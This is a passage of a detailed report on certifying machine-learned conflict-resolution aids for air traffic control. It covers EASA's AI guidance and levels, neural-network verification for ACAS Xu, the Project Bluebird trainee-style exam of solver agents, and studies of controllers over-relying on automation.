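Suppose a solver must not advise a level meant for oncoming traffic if another safe option exists. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace this requirement to the code that applies it and to the tests of that code. Training a neural network adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. The network may learn to avoid these levels, but no particular weight contains the rule, so the reviewer cannot trace the requirement to a specific part of the network.

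The usual measures of test coverage are also much less useful for a neural network. Its program is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds, so testing a single conflict might run every statement, which is the coverage DO-278A requires at AL3. Statement coverage doesn't account for the weights, which determine the network's advice.

Good results on test traffic are evidence only about similar traffic. Suppose a network always gives bad advice near a temporarily closed block of airspace, and 1 in 10,000 of the conflicts available to its developers is near such a block. A test of 3,000 conflicts has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. The network could pass without a failure, and the usual statistical rule would put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If a military exercise later closes some airspace and 1 in 50 conflicts is near it, a centre that resolves 100 conflicts a day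 would get two bad advisories daily.

A conventional solver can also mishandle closed airspace, as the FAA's 1991 prototype did. But a reviewer can read its code to find how it treats closed airspace, or whether it accounts for it at all.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's main guidance so far is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It is not binding, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval. EASA sorts applications into three levels, each with two parts, according to who decides and who acts.

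| EASA level | Who decides and acts | A conflict-resolution aid at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The human, with better information | Marks the headings that are free |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | The human, with suggestions | Advises a descent, which the controller issues by radio |
| 2A: cooperation; 2B: collaboration | Either, but the human oversees everything and can override it | Sends clearances to flights the controller has handed over |
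| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system, with a human monitoring remotely | Runs a quiet sector at night with a controller on call |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The system alone | Runs a sector with nobody watching |

EASA and the SESAR Joint Undertaking number their levels differently. SESAR's level 3, at which the controller delegates flights to the software, corresponds roughly to EASA's Level 2. An aid that only advises belongs at EASA's Level 1B.

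Small design choices can move an aid up a level. A learned solver would be at Level 2 if its advisories took effect unless the controller vetoed them, as in half of MUFASA's runs, because the system could act by itself. An aid that sends a clearance by datalink when the controller clicks "accept" is a borderline case, since the controller decides but the system carries out the action.

Level 2 also requires the controller to actually oversee the solver. In NASA's most automated arrangement, a controller could intervene at any time but had 36 aircraft in the sector and left most conflicts to the solver. It is a matter of judgement whether this counts as full oversight or remote monitoring, and that judgement determines which guidance applies.

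### What EASA asks for

A developer must first define the conditions in which the system is meant to work. EASA calls these the operational domain when they apply to the whole system, and the operational design domain when they apply to the part that contains the learned model. For a resolution aid, they might include the number of aircraft, their speeds and climb rates, the wind, the age of the radar data and the look-ahead time. If the developer trained the solver on sectors with up to 20 aircraft, the aid should stop advising when a sector has more than 20, and tell the controller that it has stopped.

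Limits on each quantity are not enough, because a combination of values can be new even when each value is in range. A strong wind, a slow climb and a crowded sector might each be common in the training data but never occur together. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers have no further guidance on how to define these domains and proposes a method.

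The data must then be correct, complete and representative of the domain. Recorded clearances are an obvious source, but controllers usually resolve conflicts early, so the recordings contain few conflicts that were resolved late. A simulator can generate as many of these as needed, but the developer then has to show that the simulated pilots and aircraft behave like real ones.

EASA introduces "learning assurance" for the training itself. This is planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model performs as required. The model must generalise to operational data it has not seen and be robust in all foreseeable conditions. EASA's W-shaped process extends the V-shaped one for conventional systems, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The developer tests the trained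 model, converts it to run on the computer that will be used in operation, and tests it again there, because the conversion can change its outputs.

A research project commissioned by EASA (2024) assessed methods for showing that data are representative and that models are robust and generalise. These methods are still immature for the most critical uses. EASA warns that current technology may be unable to meet some of the agency's objectives.

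EASA separates explanations for developers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need detail about how the model produces its outputs, from explanations for controllers, who need relevant information in time to use it. For the crossing pair, an investigator might want to know which inputs made the solver turn B instead of A, but the controller mainly needs to see that B will pass 5.9 NM from A. The system must also record enough data for monitoring and investigation. Explanations did not raise acceptance in the MAHALO trials, but investigators would need them even if controllers never looked at them.

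EASA (2026) told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September that human oversight takes more than placing a human "in the loop". It suggested asking whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. A provider whose safety argument relies on controllers catching bad advisories would have to show that controllers can do this in heavy traffic.

### The bar on critical software

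The strictest limit in Issue 02 is on how critical a learned component may be. EASA will initially not accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, at the most demanding assurance levels. For ground systems, these are levels 1 to 3 of the six in DO-278A and levels 1 and 2 of the four in ED-153. EASA will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at the lowest level that still requires evidence. It plans to revisit these limits as experience grows.

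Whether a resolution aid passes depends on its safety assessment. The limit on permitted levels does not mention advisory aids explicitly, but it favours them. If a controller would very probably catch a bad advisory, the solver may qualify for a permitted level. If the software issues clearances itself, fewer barriers remain, and the required level is likely to be too high.

EASA adds that developers should not reduce the assurance level of items inside the "AI/ML constituent", which groups the learned model with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A checker inside the constituent, however reliable, therefore could not be used to reduce the evidence the solver needs. A developer would probably have to build the checker as a separate conventional subsystem, then persuade EASA that the whole constituent should have a lower assurance level because the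 checker sits between it and the controller.

### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems at Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal to apply the framework to individual aviation domains.

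The second proposal matters more to a service provider. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which defines EASA's rulemaking task, lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, including Regulation 2017/373 on changes to air traffic services, the 2023 regulations on ground equipment, and the rules on controller licensing. Until EASA amends them, a provider has general principles for AI and detailed rules for air traffic systems, but no official text that connects the two.

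EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 applications, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and logic) and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers have trained many experimental conflict solvers by reinforcement learning. Issue 02 defers that method, so developers of these solvers have only draft guidance.

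*Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026), the newest account, reports no change in the rules. It says EASA moderated discussions on the difficulty of certifying AI at the EUROCONTROL conference on 12 and 13 November.

Projects need not wait for the rulemaking to finish, because EASA has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular case. But Issue 02's two worked examples from air traffic management cover predicting climb and descent rates and helping to space arriving aircraft. Conflict resolution appears only in Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, in a list of possible uses, so the first applicant with a learned solver would have little precedent.

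### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including requirements on risk management, data, records, transparency, human oversight and robustness. It applies to aviation mostly through aviation law. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components (Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces the wording). In NPA 2025-07, EASA tries to turn the requirements into aviation standards. The developer of a learned solver would therefore deal with EASA and the national aviation authority, not a separate AI regulator.

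The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a simplification law published in July, changed this only slightly. Article 108 already covered rules on air traffic services and their equipment. The new law extends the same duty to seven more articles of the basic aviation regulation, including those on air traffic controllers and their training. It describes this as a technical correction and leaves aviation's existing authorities in charge.

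The same law postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, but Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. The Commission must therefore already take the high-risk requirements into account in any new aviation rules, although those aviation rules may take effect much later.

### The missing standard and the FAA's roadmap

Regulators usually leave engineering detail to industry standards. SAE International, a US engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, have worked on a standard for machine learning in a joint committee since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It would do for learned systems roughly what DO-278A does for conventional ground software, and it also covers aircraft systems.

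The standard is late. When EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on how reinforcement learning differs from what the standard covers is due in June 2027. Even if the committee meets both dates, a developer who used reinforcement learning would still be waiting for a standard that covers it.

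In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than requirements. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. A provider can test a fixed solver before use and treat every update as a new version. A solver that adjusted itself after each rejected advisory would soon differ from the version the regulator examined. The roadmap also favours introducing AI gradually, starting where risk is low, and warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it.

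### Proofs about ACAS Xu

Besides testing networks, researchers have proved facts about some small ones, most famously those built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's designers had scored the possible actions for each situation in advance to find the best one, and stored the scores in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for typical avionics. Other researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

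Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading relative to the drone, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights. It returns a score for each of five actions (no alert, or a gentle or sharp turn to either side), and the system advises the action with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

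In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks. One is that "no alert" must not get the best score when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Their program searches for any set of inputs that fits this description and breaks the rule, rather than testing a sample of situations. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the property for every situation in the range.

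This is possible because each unit does something simple. It computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs

$$\max(0,\,z),$$

so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. Once the program fixes which units are on, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations, which standard methods handle quickly. With 300 units there are up to $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, on-off patterns. The program avoids most of them by deciding a unit's state only when the answer depends on it. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so some networks may take impractically long.

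The program proved the head-on property for all 42 networks the researchers tried. It also found a situation in which a network broke a different rule, about which advice may follow a gentle left turn. Some checks took many hours, and several ran out of time.

These proofs don't establish safety, because a network could have all ten properties and still lead a drone into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. Julian and Kochenderfer addressed this in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) by bounding the network's advice in every small region of possible encounters, then calculating everywhere the two aircraft could go under that advice. They proved that networks similar to those of ACAS Xu avoided collisions if the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. When they relaxed the limits, unsafe encounters became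 possible.

Most such proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding can undermine them by constructing images that a supposedly verified network misclassified.

### What newer methods can handle

Verification has since become much faster. Newer tools calculate upper and lower bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer. By 2022 the best tools in an annual competition answered nearly all the ACAS Xu questions within two minutes each. The same tools can prove some properties of image networks with millions of weights, though usually only that tiny changes to a particular image do not alter the network's output.

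A similar proof for a solver would show that its advice stays the same if the radar position of aircraft B is off by, say, 0.1 NM. That would help with unstable advice, but a developer could prove it only for cases that aren't near ties. In a near tie, A and B are due at the crossing point at almost the same time, so a small position error can switch the smallest safe turn from one side to the other.

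The size of the traffic problem may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. Two aircraft in level flight take five numbers to describe, but ten take 37, and climbs, wind and closed airspace add more. A proof that covers wide ranges of 37 inputs is much harder than one that covers five.

The developer also has to state what to prove. ACAS Xu had a trusted table to compare with, but a solver trained on controllers' clearances has no equivalent. "The advised path keeps all ten aircraft apart" is a clear requirement, but proving it for every possible sector means reasoning about the network and the aircraft's future motion together. Checking it for one advisory means comparing nine pairs of paths.

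### Three routes for a designer

A designer can try to verify the network, add a checker for its outputs, or limit it to tasks where its errors do little harm.

| Route | What the network does | What the developer must show about it | Effect of a bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Proposes the resolution | That it is safe throughout its domain | The controller may see an unsafe advisory |
| Freeze and guard | Proposes the resolution | That it usually gives good advice | The checker blocks the advisory |
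| Rank | Orders resolutions from a conventional program | That its order is useful | The controller sees a safe but less suitable option first |

Verification gives the strongest result, but for now it works only on small networks with few inputs and precise requirements. It could suit a component that handles one pair of aircraft at a time. In 2021, a French team including Damour, de Grancey and Pagetti proposed a compromise for ACAS Xu that used the network where they could show it agreed with the original table, and kept part of the table for the rest. A sector-wide solver has no original table to use instead. The developer also has to repeat the proofs after every retraining, because each one produces a new network.

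If the network is frozen and a conventional checker screens its outputs, most of the safety evidence concerns the checker. The network's behaviour on unfamiliar traffic then mainly affects how often the aid can offer a resolution. Unfamiliar traffic is likely to be difficult, though, so a network that fails on it would leave controllers without advice when they most want it. A frozen network also becomes outdated as routes and aircraft change, so the provider has to monitor how often the checker blocks its outputs. EASA accepts similar reasoning for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, which may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. EASA has not extended this to software that advises controllers, and its rule against reducing assurance levels suggests that it would be more cautious there.

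Ranking options is the least demanding use of a network. For the crossing pair, a conventional program might find that B can turn 5 degrees left, that A can turn 10 degrees right, or that B can descend 2,000 feet, and confirm that each option keeps the required buffer from all other traffic. A network trained on controllers' choices then ranks these options for display. If every option is safe, the one ranked first is safe too. The designer can also limit the delay caused by a poor ranking by removing any option that delays a flight by, say, two minutes more than the quickest. If the network fails altogether, the aid can list the options in a fixed order.

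This route also makes it practical to tailor the aid to each controller. Van Rooijen and colleagues trained three networks per person, so a centre with 200 controllers would need 600. Verifying them all as solvers, and again after each retraining, would be a huge task. As rankers, they could all work behind the same generator and checker, and if the regulator agreed, the provider could define in advance which changes to them need no new approval.

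A network that only ranks resolutions cannot find one that the conventional program missed, so it does not help when ten aircraft are in conflict and the search runs out of time. Ranking can also do some harm even when every option on the list is safe. If the network always put the option with the smallest margin first, controllers who usually take the top option would gradually work with less room for error. The provider would have to monitor the margins of accepted advisories as well as how many are accepted.

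Ranking is probably the best choice for a first approval, because it needs the fewest new kinds of evidence and fits EASA's preference for less critical uses. A guarded solver could follow once a provider has a few years of data on how the network behaves in live traffic.

A conventional program may still fall under some of the AI rules. Waller's slides class search and optimisation methods as a form of AI, and the European Union's 2026 law includes them in its list of AI technologies. Most solvers built over the past thirty years use search or optimisation. EASA says that it is not targeting rule-based algorithms it has already certified and that it will define a boundary for each technique. If it draws those boundaries widely, a designer who avoids machine learning to simplify approval may still have to meet some of the same requirements.

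## What happens when a solver is examined like a trainee controller?

Trainee controllers qualify by controlling simulated traffic in front of instructors, who judge their methods as well as whether the aircraft stay apart. No one has to prove that a trainee will always act correctly. In 2025, Carvell and colleagues put two programs from Project Bluebird through the same kind of exam. The assessor recorded no loss of separation in the comments on either program but failed both on safety.

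The researchers argue that academic solvers have not reached control rooms partly because their developers simplify the problem to suit the method. A high score on a simplified problem is weak evidence that a solver can handle real traffic. An existing exam for trainee controllers is harder to simplify in this way, although the researchers did have to leave out some of it.

### From trainee course to Machine Basic Training

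All NATS trainees take the Area Basic course, with five months of classes and about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Trainees who pass move on to more advanced training, not to live traffic. British regulations set the course's objectives, and instructors assess 39 of them by watching trainees control traffic. The researchers adapted these objectives for software over a year, in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, and call the result Machine Basic Training.

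The course grades six competencies, and the software version keeps four:

- **Safety:** ensuring separation, so that aircraft stay apart even without further instructions.
- **Controlling:** choosing turns, climbs and descents that suit the aircraft and get them through the sector.
- **Planning:** foreseeing conflicts and preparing for them in good time.
- **Coordination:** handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed point and level.

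The researchers left out communication because the programs send clearances as data instead of speaking. They also left out human factors, which include a trainee's attitude and resilience after a mistake.

Developers can practise on the course exercises without limit, but the college hides the exam exercises from them, as it does from trainees. The exam consists of three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches each one, writes a report and grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed threshold for a satisfactory mark, but the assessor will usually forgive an isolated slip and not a repeated fault. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

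### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk is a decision tree that its developers built from training materials, interviews with controllers and instructors' comments on its practice exercises. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and the time they spend below cruising level. If two aircraft have to swap levels, for example, Hawk can turn both so that they pass each other at a safe distance as one climbs and the other descends.

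Falcon represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for the most efficient plans that keep the aircraft apart and deliver them to their agreed exits.

| Program and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
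| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the exit conditions. It scored lower than Hawk for controlling because it tended to look for highly optimised paths, while the college teaches orderly methods that a controller can repeat. Hawk's rules came from controllers, so instructors recognised its techniques more easily. But in January it failed to get three aircraft to their exit levels, and one missed its level by enough to involve two other sectors.

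In response to the assessor's comments, the developers gave exit levels more priority and made Hawk identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level, and the assessor noted that Hawk was now planning ahead.

Some of this improvement may be specific to the exam. The researchers checked the simulator's accuracy on three exam exercises, which suggests that Hawk faced the same three both times. If so, the exercises were no longer fully hidden by the second attempt, because Hawk's developers already had detailed comments on them.

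Computing power also affected the January results. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association of air navigation service providers, Richard Cannon of NATS says that one agent could keep up with real time only after the team limited how far ahead it planned. He says it then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed. He does not name the agent. It could be Falcon, because an optimiser is more likely to run short of computing time, or Hawk, because it was the one that failed coordination. Either way, the changes that let a solver run in real time can lose it marks elsewhere.

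### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

The assessor found that Falcon never lost separation but that there were "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Carvell and colleagues quote similar comments on Hawk, without saying which round they come from. Hawk also maintained separation throughout, but it issued one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times, an average of once every 15 minutes over the exam's three half-hour exercises.

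A variation on the crossing pair shows how this can happen. Suppose aircraft B is cruising 2,000 feet above aircraft A, must leave the sector 2,000 feet below A, and will come within 5 NM of A in five minutes. A program could clear B for the whole descent. At 1,000 feet a minute, B would be 1,000 feet below A after three minutes, with two minutes to spare. At only 500 feet a minute, however, B would be 500 feet below A when they came within 5 NM, and they would lose separation. The fail-safe method is to stop B 1,000 feet above A and continue the descent once the aircraft have passed each other.

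In a simulator where B descends as predicted, neither method leads to a loss of separation. A program that counts losses would score them equally, but an instructor would give the first a lower mark.

A program can check an aircraft's rate of climb every few seconds without getting tired, but it cannot correct a slow descent if the radio fails. This standard may therefore still be reasonable for software, even though experienced controllers sometimes clear an aircraft through another's level after checking its rate of climb. Predictions are also more accurate in the exam than they would be in practice. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) point out in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the college's simulations lack the uncertainty about aircraft performance that makes real flights drift away from predictions. Small safety margins are therefore less likely to prove inadequate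 in the exam than over London.

Judging the method also yields more information from a short test. Losses of separation are too rare to measure in 90 minutes, but six failures to ensure separation are enough to show a pattern and give developers something to reduce. Nobody has yet measured how often such failures would lead to a loss of separation in real traffic, so the six failures cannot be converted into a level of risk.

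### Would another instructor have agreed?

Carvell and colleagues tested how much the grades depend on who gives them by replaying 19 half-hour sessions, some controlled by trainees and some by software. At least seven college instructors independently scored each session. The mean Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two instructors ranked the sessions identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

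These two figures are nearly the same measurement. If $m$ instructors rank the sessions without ties, the mean correlation is

$$\bar{\rho}=\frac{mW-1}{m-1},$$

so a W of 0.64 among seven instructors implies a mean correlation of 0.58.

When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, agreement fell far below these values, so the instructors were responding to something in the sessions. They also agreed about as well on software as on trainees, which they might not have done if the software had controlled traffic too strangely for them to share a basis for judging it.

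Still, 0.59 is only moderate agreement. Averaging the marks of seven instructors would raise the reliability to about 0.9 by the standard formula, but in the exam only one instructor watches each exercise. The final assessor can overrule a grade that the report does not support, but may never learn of an error the instructor missed. A different instructor would probably also fail Hawk on safety, because that failure rests on repeated faults, but might not confirm a borderline pass. Instructors who teach the same method could also agree with one another and all miss the same problem.

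### How closely the simulator matched the college's

The programs took the exam in Project Bluebird's simulator, BluebirdDT, and any difference between how aircraft fly there and in the college's simulator could add or remove a conflict. To check for such differences, the researchers fed BluebirdDT the clearances from 46 trainee sessions on the college's simulator, covering the three exam exercises, and compared the flight paths from the two simulators.

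Average errors across the three exercises ranged from 0.17 to 0.26 NM horizontally and from 10 to 37 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 NM and 500 feet, below which an error was unlikely to change the conflicts. In the worst exercise, about 8 per cent of aircraft exceeded a limit, but the researchers checked these by hand and found no significant effect. The limits are generous, since an error of 2.5 NM could turn the crossing pair's 5.9 NM pass into a loss of separation, but the average horizontal errors were about a tenth of that or less.

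The comparison left out aircraft that had received clearances the simulator or the agents do not use. It also shows only that one simulator reproduces another. Keane and colleagues are building a structured argument that BluebirdDT is accurate enough for training and testing agents on the college exercises and on real sectors. They do not yet claim to have completed this argument, which does not cover operational safety.

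### Mallard's answer to the safety grade

Mallard, the agent that Kent and colleagues described in January 2026, makes ensured separation part of its definition of a conflict. If two aircraft would lose separation after a radio failure, Mallard treats them as in conflict even if its planned clearances would keep them apart. It would also reject the straight descent in the example above, but only if one of its simulated variations included a slow enough descent, because it protects only against the variations it simulates.

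Kent and colleagues designed Mallard for future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 NM to either side, so the two outer lanes are 7 NM apart. The navigation standard keeps each aircraft within 1 NM of its lane, which leaves at least 5 NM between aircraft in the outer lanes. If the radio fails, an aircraft in a lane continues along it, whereas one on an assigned heading could fly into other traffic or out of the sector.

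Mallard also ties later clearances to events instead of clock times. It might return an aircraft to its route once the other aircraft has passed, so the plan still works if either is early or late. It sorts conflicts into 36 types by relative heading, relative speed and whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending. Each type has its own ranked list of familiar manoeuvres, which should make Mallard's controlling easier for instructors to recognise than Falcon's.

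Controllers and instructors who went through example scenarios found that Mallard's logic broadly matched their own. But by January 2026 its developers had tried it on only a small subset of the course exercises and had yet to assess it fully. If the researchers added Mallard's lanes to the Medway sector for the exam, Mallard would have an advantage that trainees lack, and its grades would not be comparable with theirs. Mallard also plans with BluebirdDT, the simulator that runs the exam, so an error in how BluebirdDT models aircraft could affect both the plan and the test and go unnoticed.

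Later accounts of the project report no further round of exams. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) announces two national awards. Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* is an open-source version of the simulator, released with a competition for developers of control agents. Carvell and colleagues had planned an open set of exercises because the college's are confidential. Outside researchers could then compare their solvers on the same traffic, but the organisers would need to withhold some exercises to keep a hidden test.

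### What a pass would be worth to a regulator

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* describes Hawk's August result as close to a passing grade. Hawk failed only one competency, but it was the one that matters most to a regulator.

A pass would also be based on a small sample. Even with 20 aircraft always on the screen, 90 minutes of traffic amounts to 30 flight hours, while demonstrating SESAR's strictest target for a misleading aid would take 1.5 million flight hours. After three faultless exercises, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the solver's failure rate in similar exercises would still be 63 per cent.

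The college examines trainees on the same three exercises, but it has also watched them work through the course and knows from years of experience how people who pass go on to perform. It can expect a trainee who handles a crossing conflict well to also understand a pilot who reports smoke in the cabin, and to ask for help when something makes no sense. Software can handle the crossing conflict without having either of these abilities.

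The parts the researchers left out of the exam widen this gap. Candidates do not have to resolve a conflict by negotiating with a neighbouring sector, and the researchers can switch off the wind for an agent that cannot handle it. The exam also does not require the correct levels for each direction of flight, although a solver that recommended wrong-way levels annoyed American controllers in 2013.

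Software has an advantage over a trainee because it can take the exam many times. BluebirdDT runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one computer could get through 1,000 variations of a half-hour exercise in ten hours. An instructor would need 500 hours to watch them. The simulator already counts losses of separation and calculates indicators of whether separation is assured. A provider could use these measures to pick out suspicious runs from thousands, then ask instructors to judge those and a random selection of the rest. The random selection matters because an agent tuned to an indicator may satisfy it without controlling safely.

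In a safety argument, the exam would work best as evidence that a solver's methods are sound by controllers' standards, alongside separate evidence on rare failures, software and data. It would also need adapting for an aid that only advises, because Hawk and Falcon issued their own clearances. Keane and colleagues place the project's agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3. An exam for an advisory aid would have to grade the controller and the aid working together.

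Britain has no established way to use such a result. The regulator certified the course for people, and Carvell and colleagues say only that they will discuss a more formal framework with the regulator. No learned agent has passed the exam, but *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a hypothetical case study, describes one that passes and then advises a controller in a supervised trial on live traffic. It leaves open whether an exam so far used to test rule-based and optimisation-based solvers also suits an agent whose reasons are hard to extract.

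The project's next planned step carries less risk. In the magazine *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe trials planned for 2026 in which an agent would receive live flight data but control only simulated copies of the aircraft. The researchers would compare its work with that of the controllers on duty. Keane and colleagues report that the project now has the live data feed. Such trials would expose an agent to real weather, late pilots and messy data. They would not show how pilots respond to the agent's clearances, and the simulated traffic would diverge from the real traffic once the agent turned an aircraft that the controller had left alone.

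Even then, nobody would know whether a good exam grade predicts good controlling. NATS faces the same question about people, because it now uses the simulator to help select trainees. It expects to learn how well this selection works once the first group has gone through the college and started operational work. Nobody can check a program's exam grade in a comparable way until programs have a record on real traffic.

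## Can controllers rely on an aid too much, and who answers when it is wrong?

Accepting bad advice raises an aid's acceptance rate as much as accepting good advice. Suppose a programming error makes an aid advise turning aircraft B of the crossing pair 3 degrees right instead of 3 degrees left. If the controller accepted, the aircraft would pass about 0.2 NM apart instead of 5.9. Higher acceptance makes traffic safer only if controllers still reject advisories like this one, but experiments suggest that people with an aid can overlook problems they would have noticed without it.

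### Conflicts the software misses

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose more of their own routes and share decisions with controllers. In one experiment, a reliable conflict aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In another, the aid was sometimes wrong, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. This result covers only one conflict, but it is hard to get many such results from the same people, because someone who has just seen an aid fail starts checking it.

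Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, also studied a single automation failure, with 192 participants in simulated air traffic control. Some participants had software that highlighted conflicts and near misses but left them to resolve the conflicts, some had software that resolved conflicts itself, and some had both. The table compares how many people in each group missed the failure.

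| Software provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver only | Resolver | – |
| Highlighting and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolver | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

The group that performed worst resolved every conflict by hand. Bowden and colleagues suggest that these participants relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look, so they missed a conflict it left out. Leaving the decision to the controller, as the Maastricht display does, therefore doesn't prevent over-reliance. Independent highlighting also served as a checker by helping people catch a faulty resolver, but when both failed, people did worse than if they had never had the highlighting (second and third rows).

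More automation usually makes routine work better and recovery from failure worse, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found part of this pattern in a study of 204 students. Software handled 24 of 30 conflicts for each student and missed six. Students whose software only highlighted possible conflicts resolved the missed ones faster than students whose software normally resolved conflicts for them. In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they felt more tired or more burdened by the work than they usually did.

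Trust was a poor warning sign of over-reliance. Students resolved more of the conflicts the software missed when they trusted it more than usual, whereas in an earlier study by the same group, rising trust slowed people's responses. These students had under an hour of training and practice at controlling by hand, a median of eight aircraft on screen, and software that failed one time in five. No regulator would approve an aid that failed so often, and a controller who saw a failure once a year might be much less ready for it.

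Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, studied losses of separation in live traffic over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that happened even though the conflict detector was working as designed. They suggest that examining the tool's potential conflicts leaves controllers less time to look for others. A resolution aid could make this worse, because each advisory is one more thing to examine.

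### Do false alerts breed neglect?

Controllers might also learn to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, and then ignore a true one. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this "cry wolf" effect in recorded data on 495 en-route conflict alerts. Overall, 45 per cent were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they were ignoring true ones or responding late. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and adds that losses of separation were no more common where false alerts were more frequent.

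The comparison covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. The result was also good because these controllers were watching the traffic themselves, with the alert as a back-up. If an aid took over the watching, they would have less to judge its alerts against. Even in this study, when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the alert but were less inclined to act on it.

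Other counts of unwanted alerts are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated from how long alerts lasted and how controllers responded that 62 per cent of American en-route conflict alerts were a nuisance. A nuisance alert is not necessarily false, as it may concern a conflict the controller is already resolving. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African upper airspace, warns that if false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers might disregard those alarms as well.

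Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, pooled 34 comparisons from 12 studies for the FAA and estimated that people do better with an aid than without one once it is right about 65 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 72). Most of the studies were about tasks outside air traffic control, such as driving and screening baggage. Only two comparisons involved certified controllers, who gained almost nothing from an aid that was right 67 per cent of the time and a moderate amount from one that was right 75 per cent.

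The percentage also depends on what counts as being right. It is

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{H+CR}{H+CR+M+FA},$$

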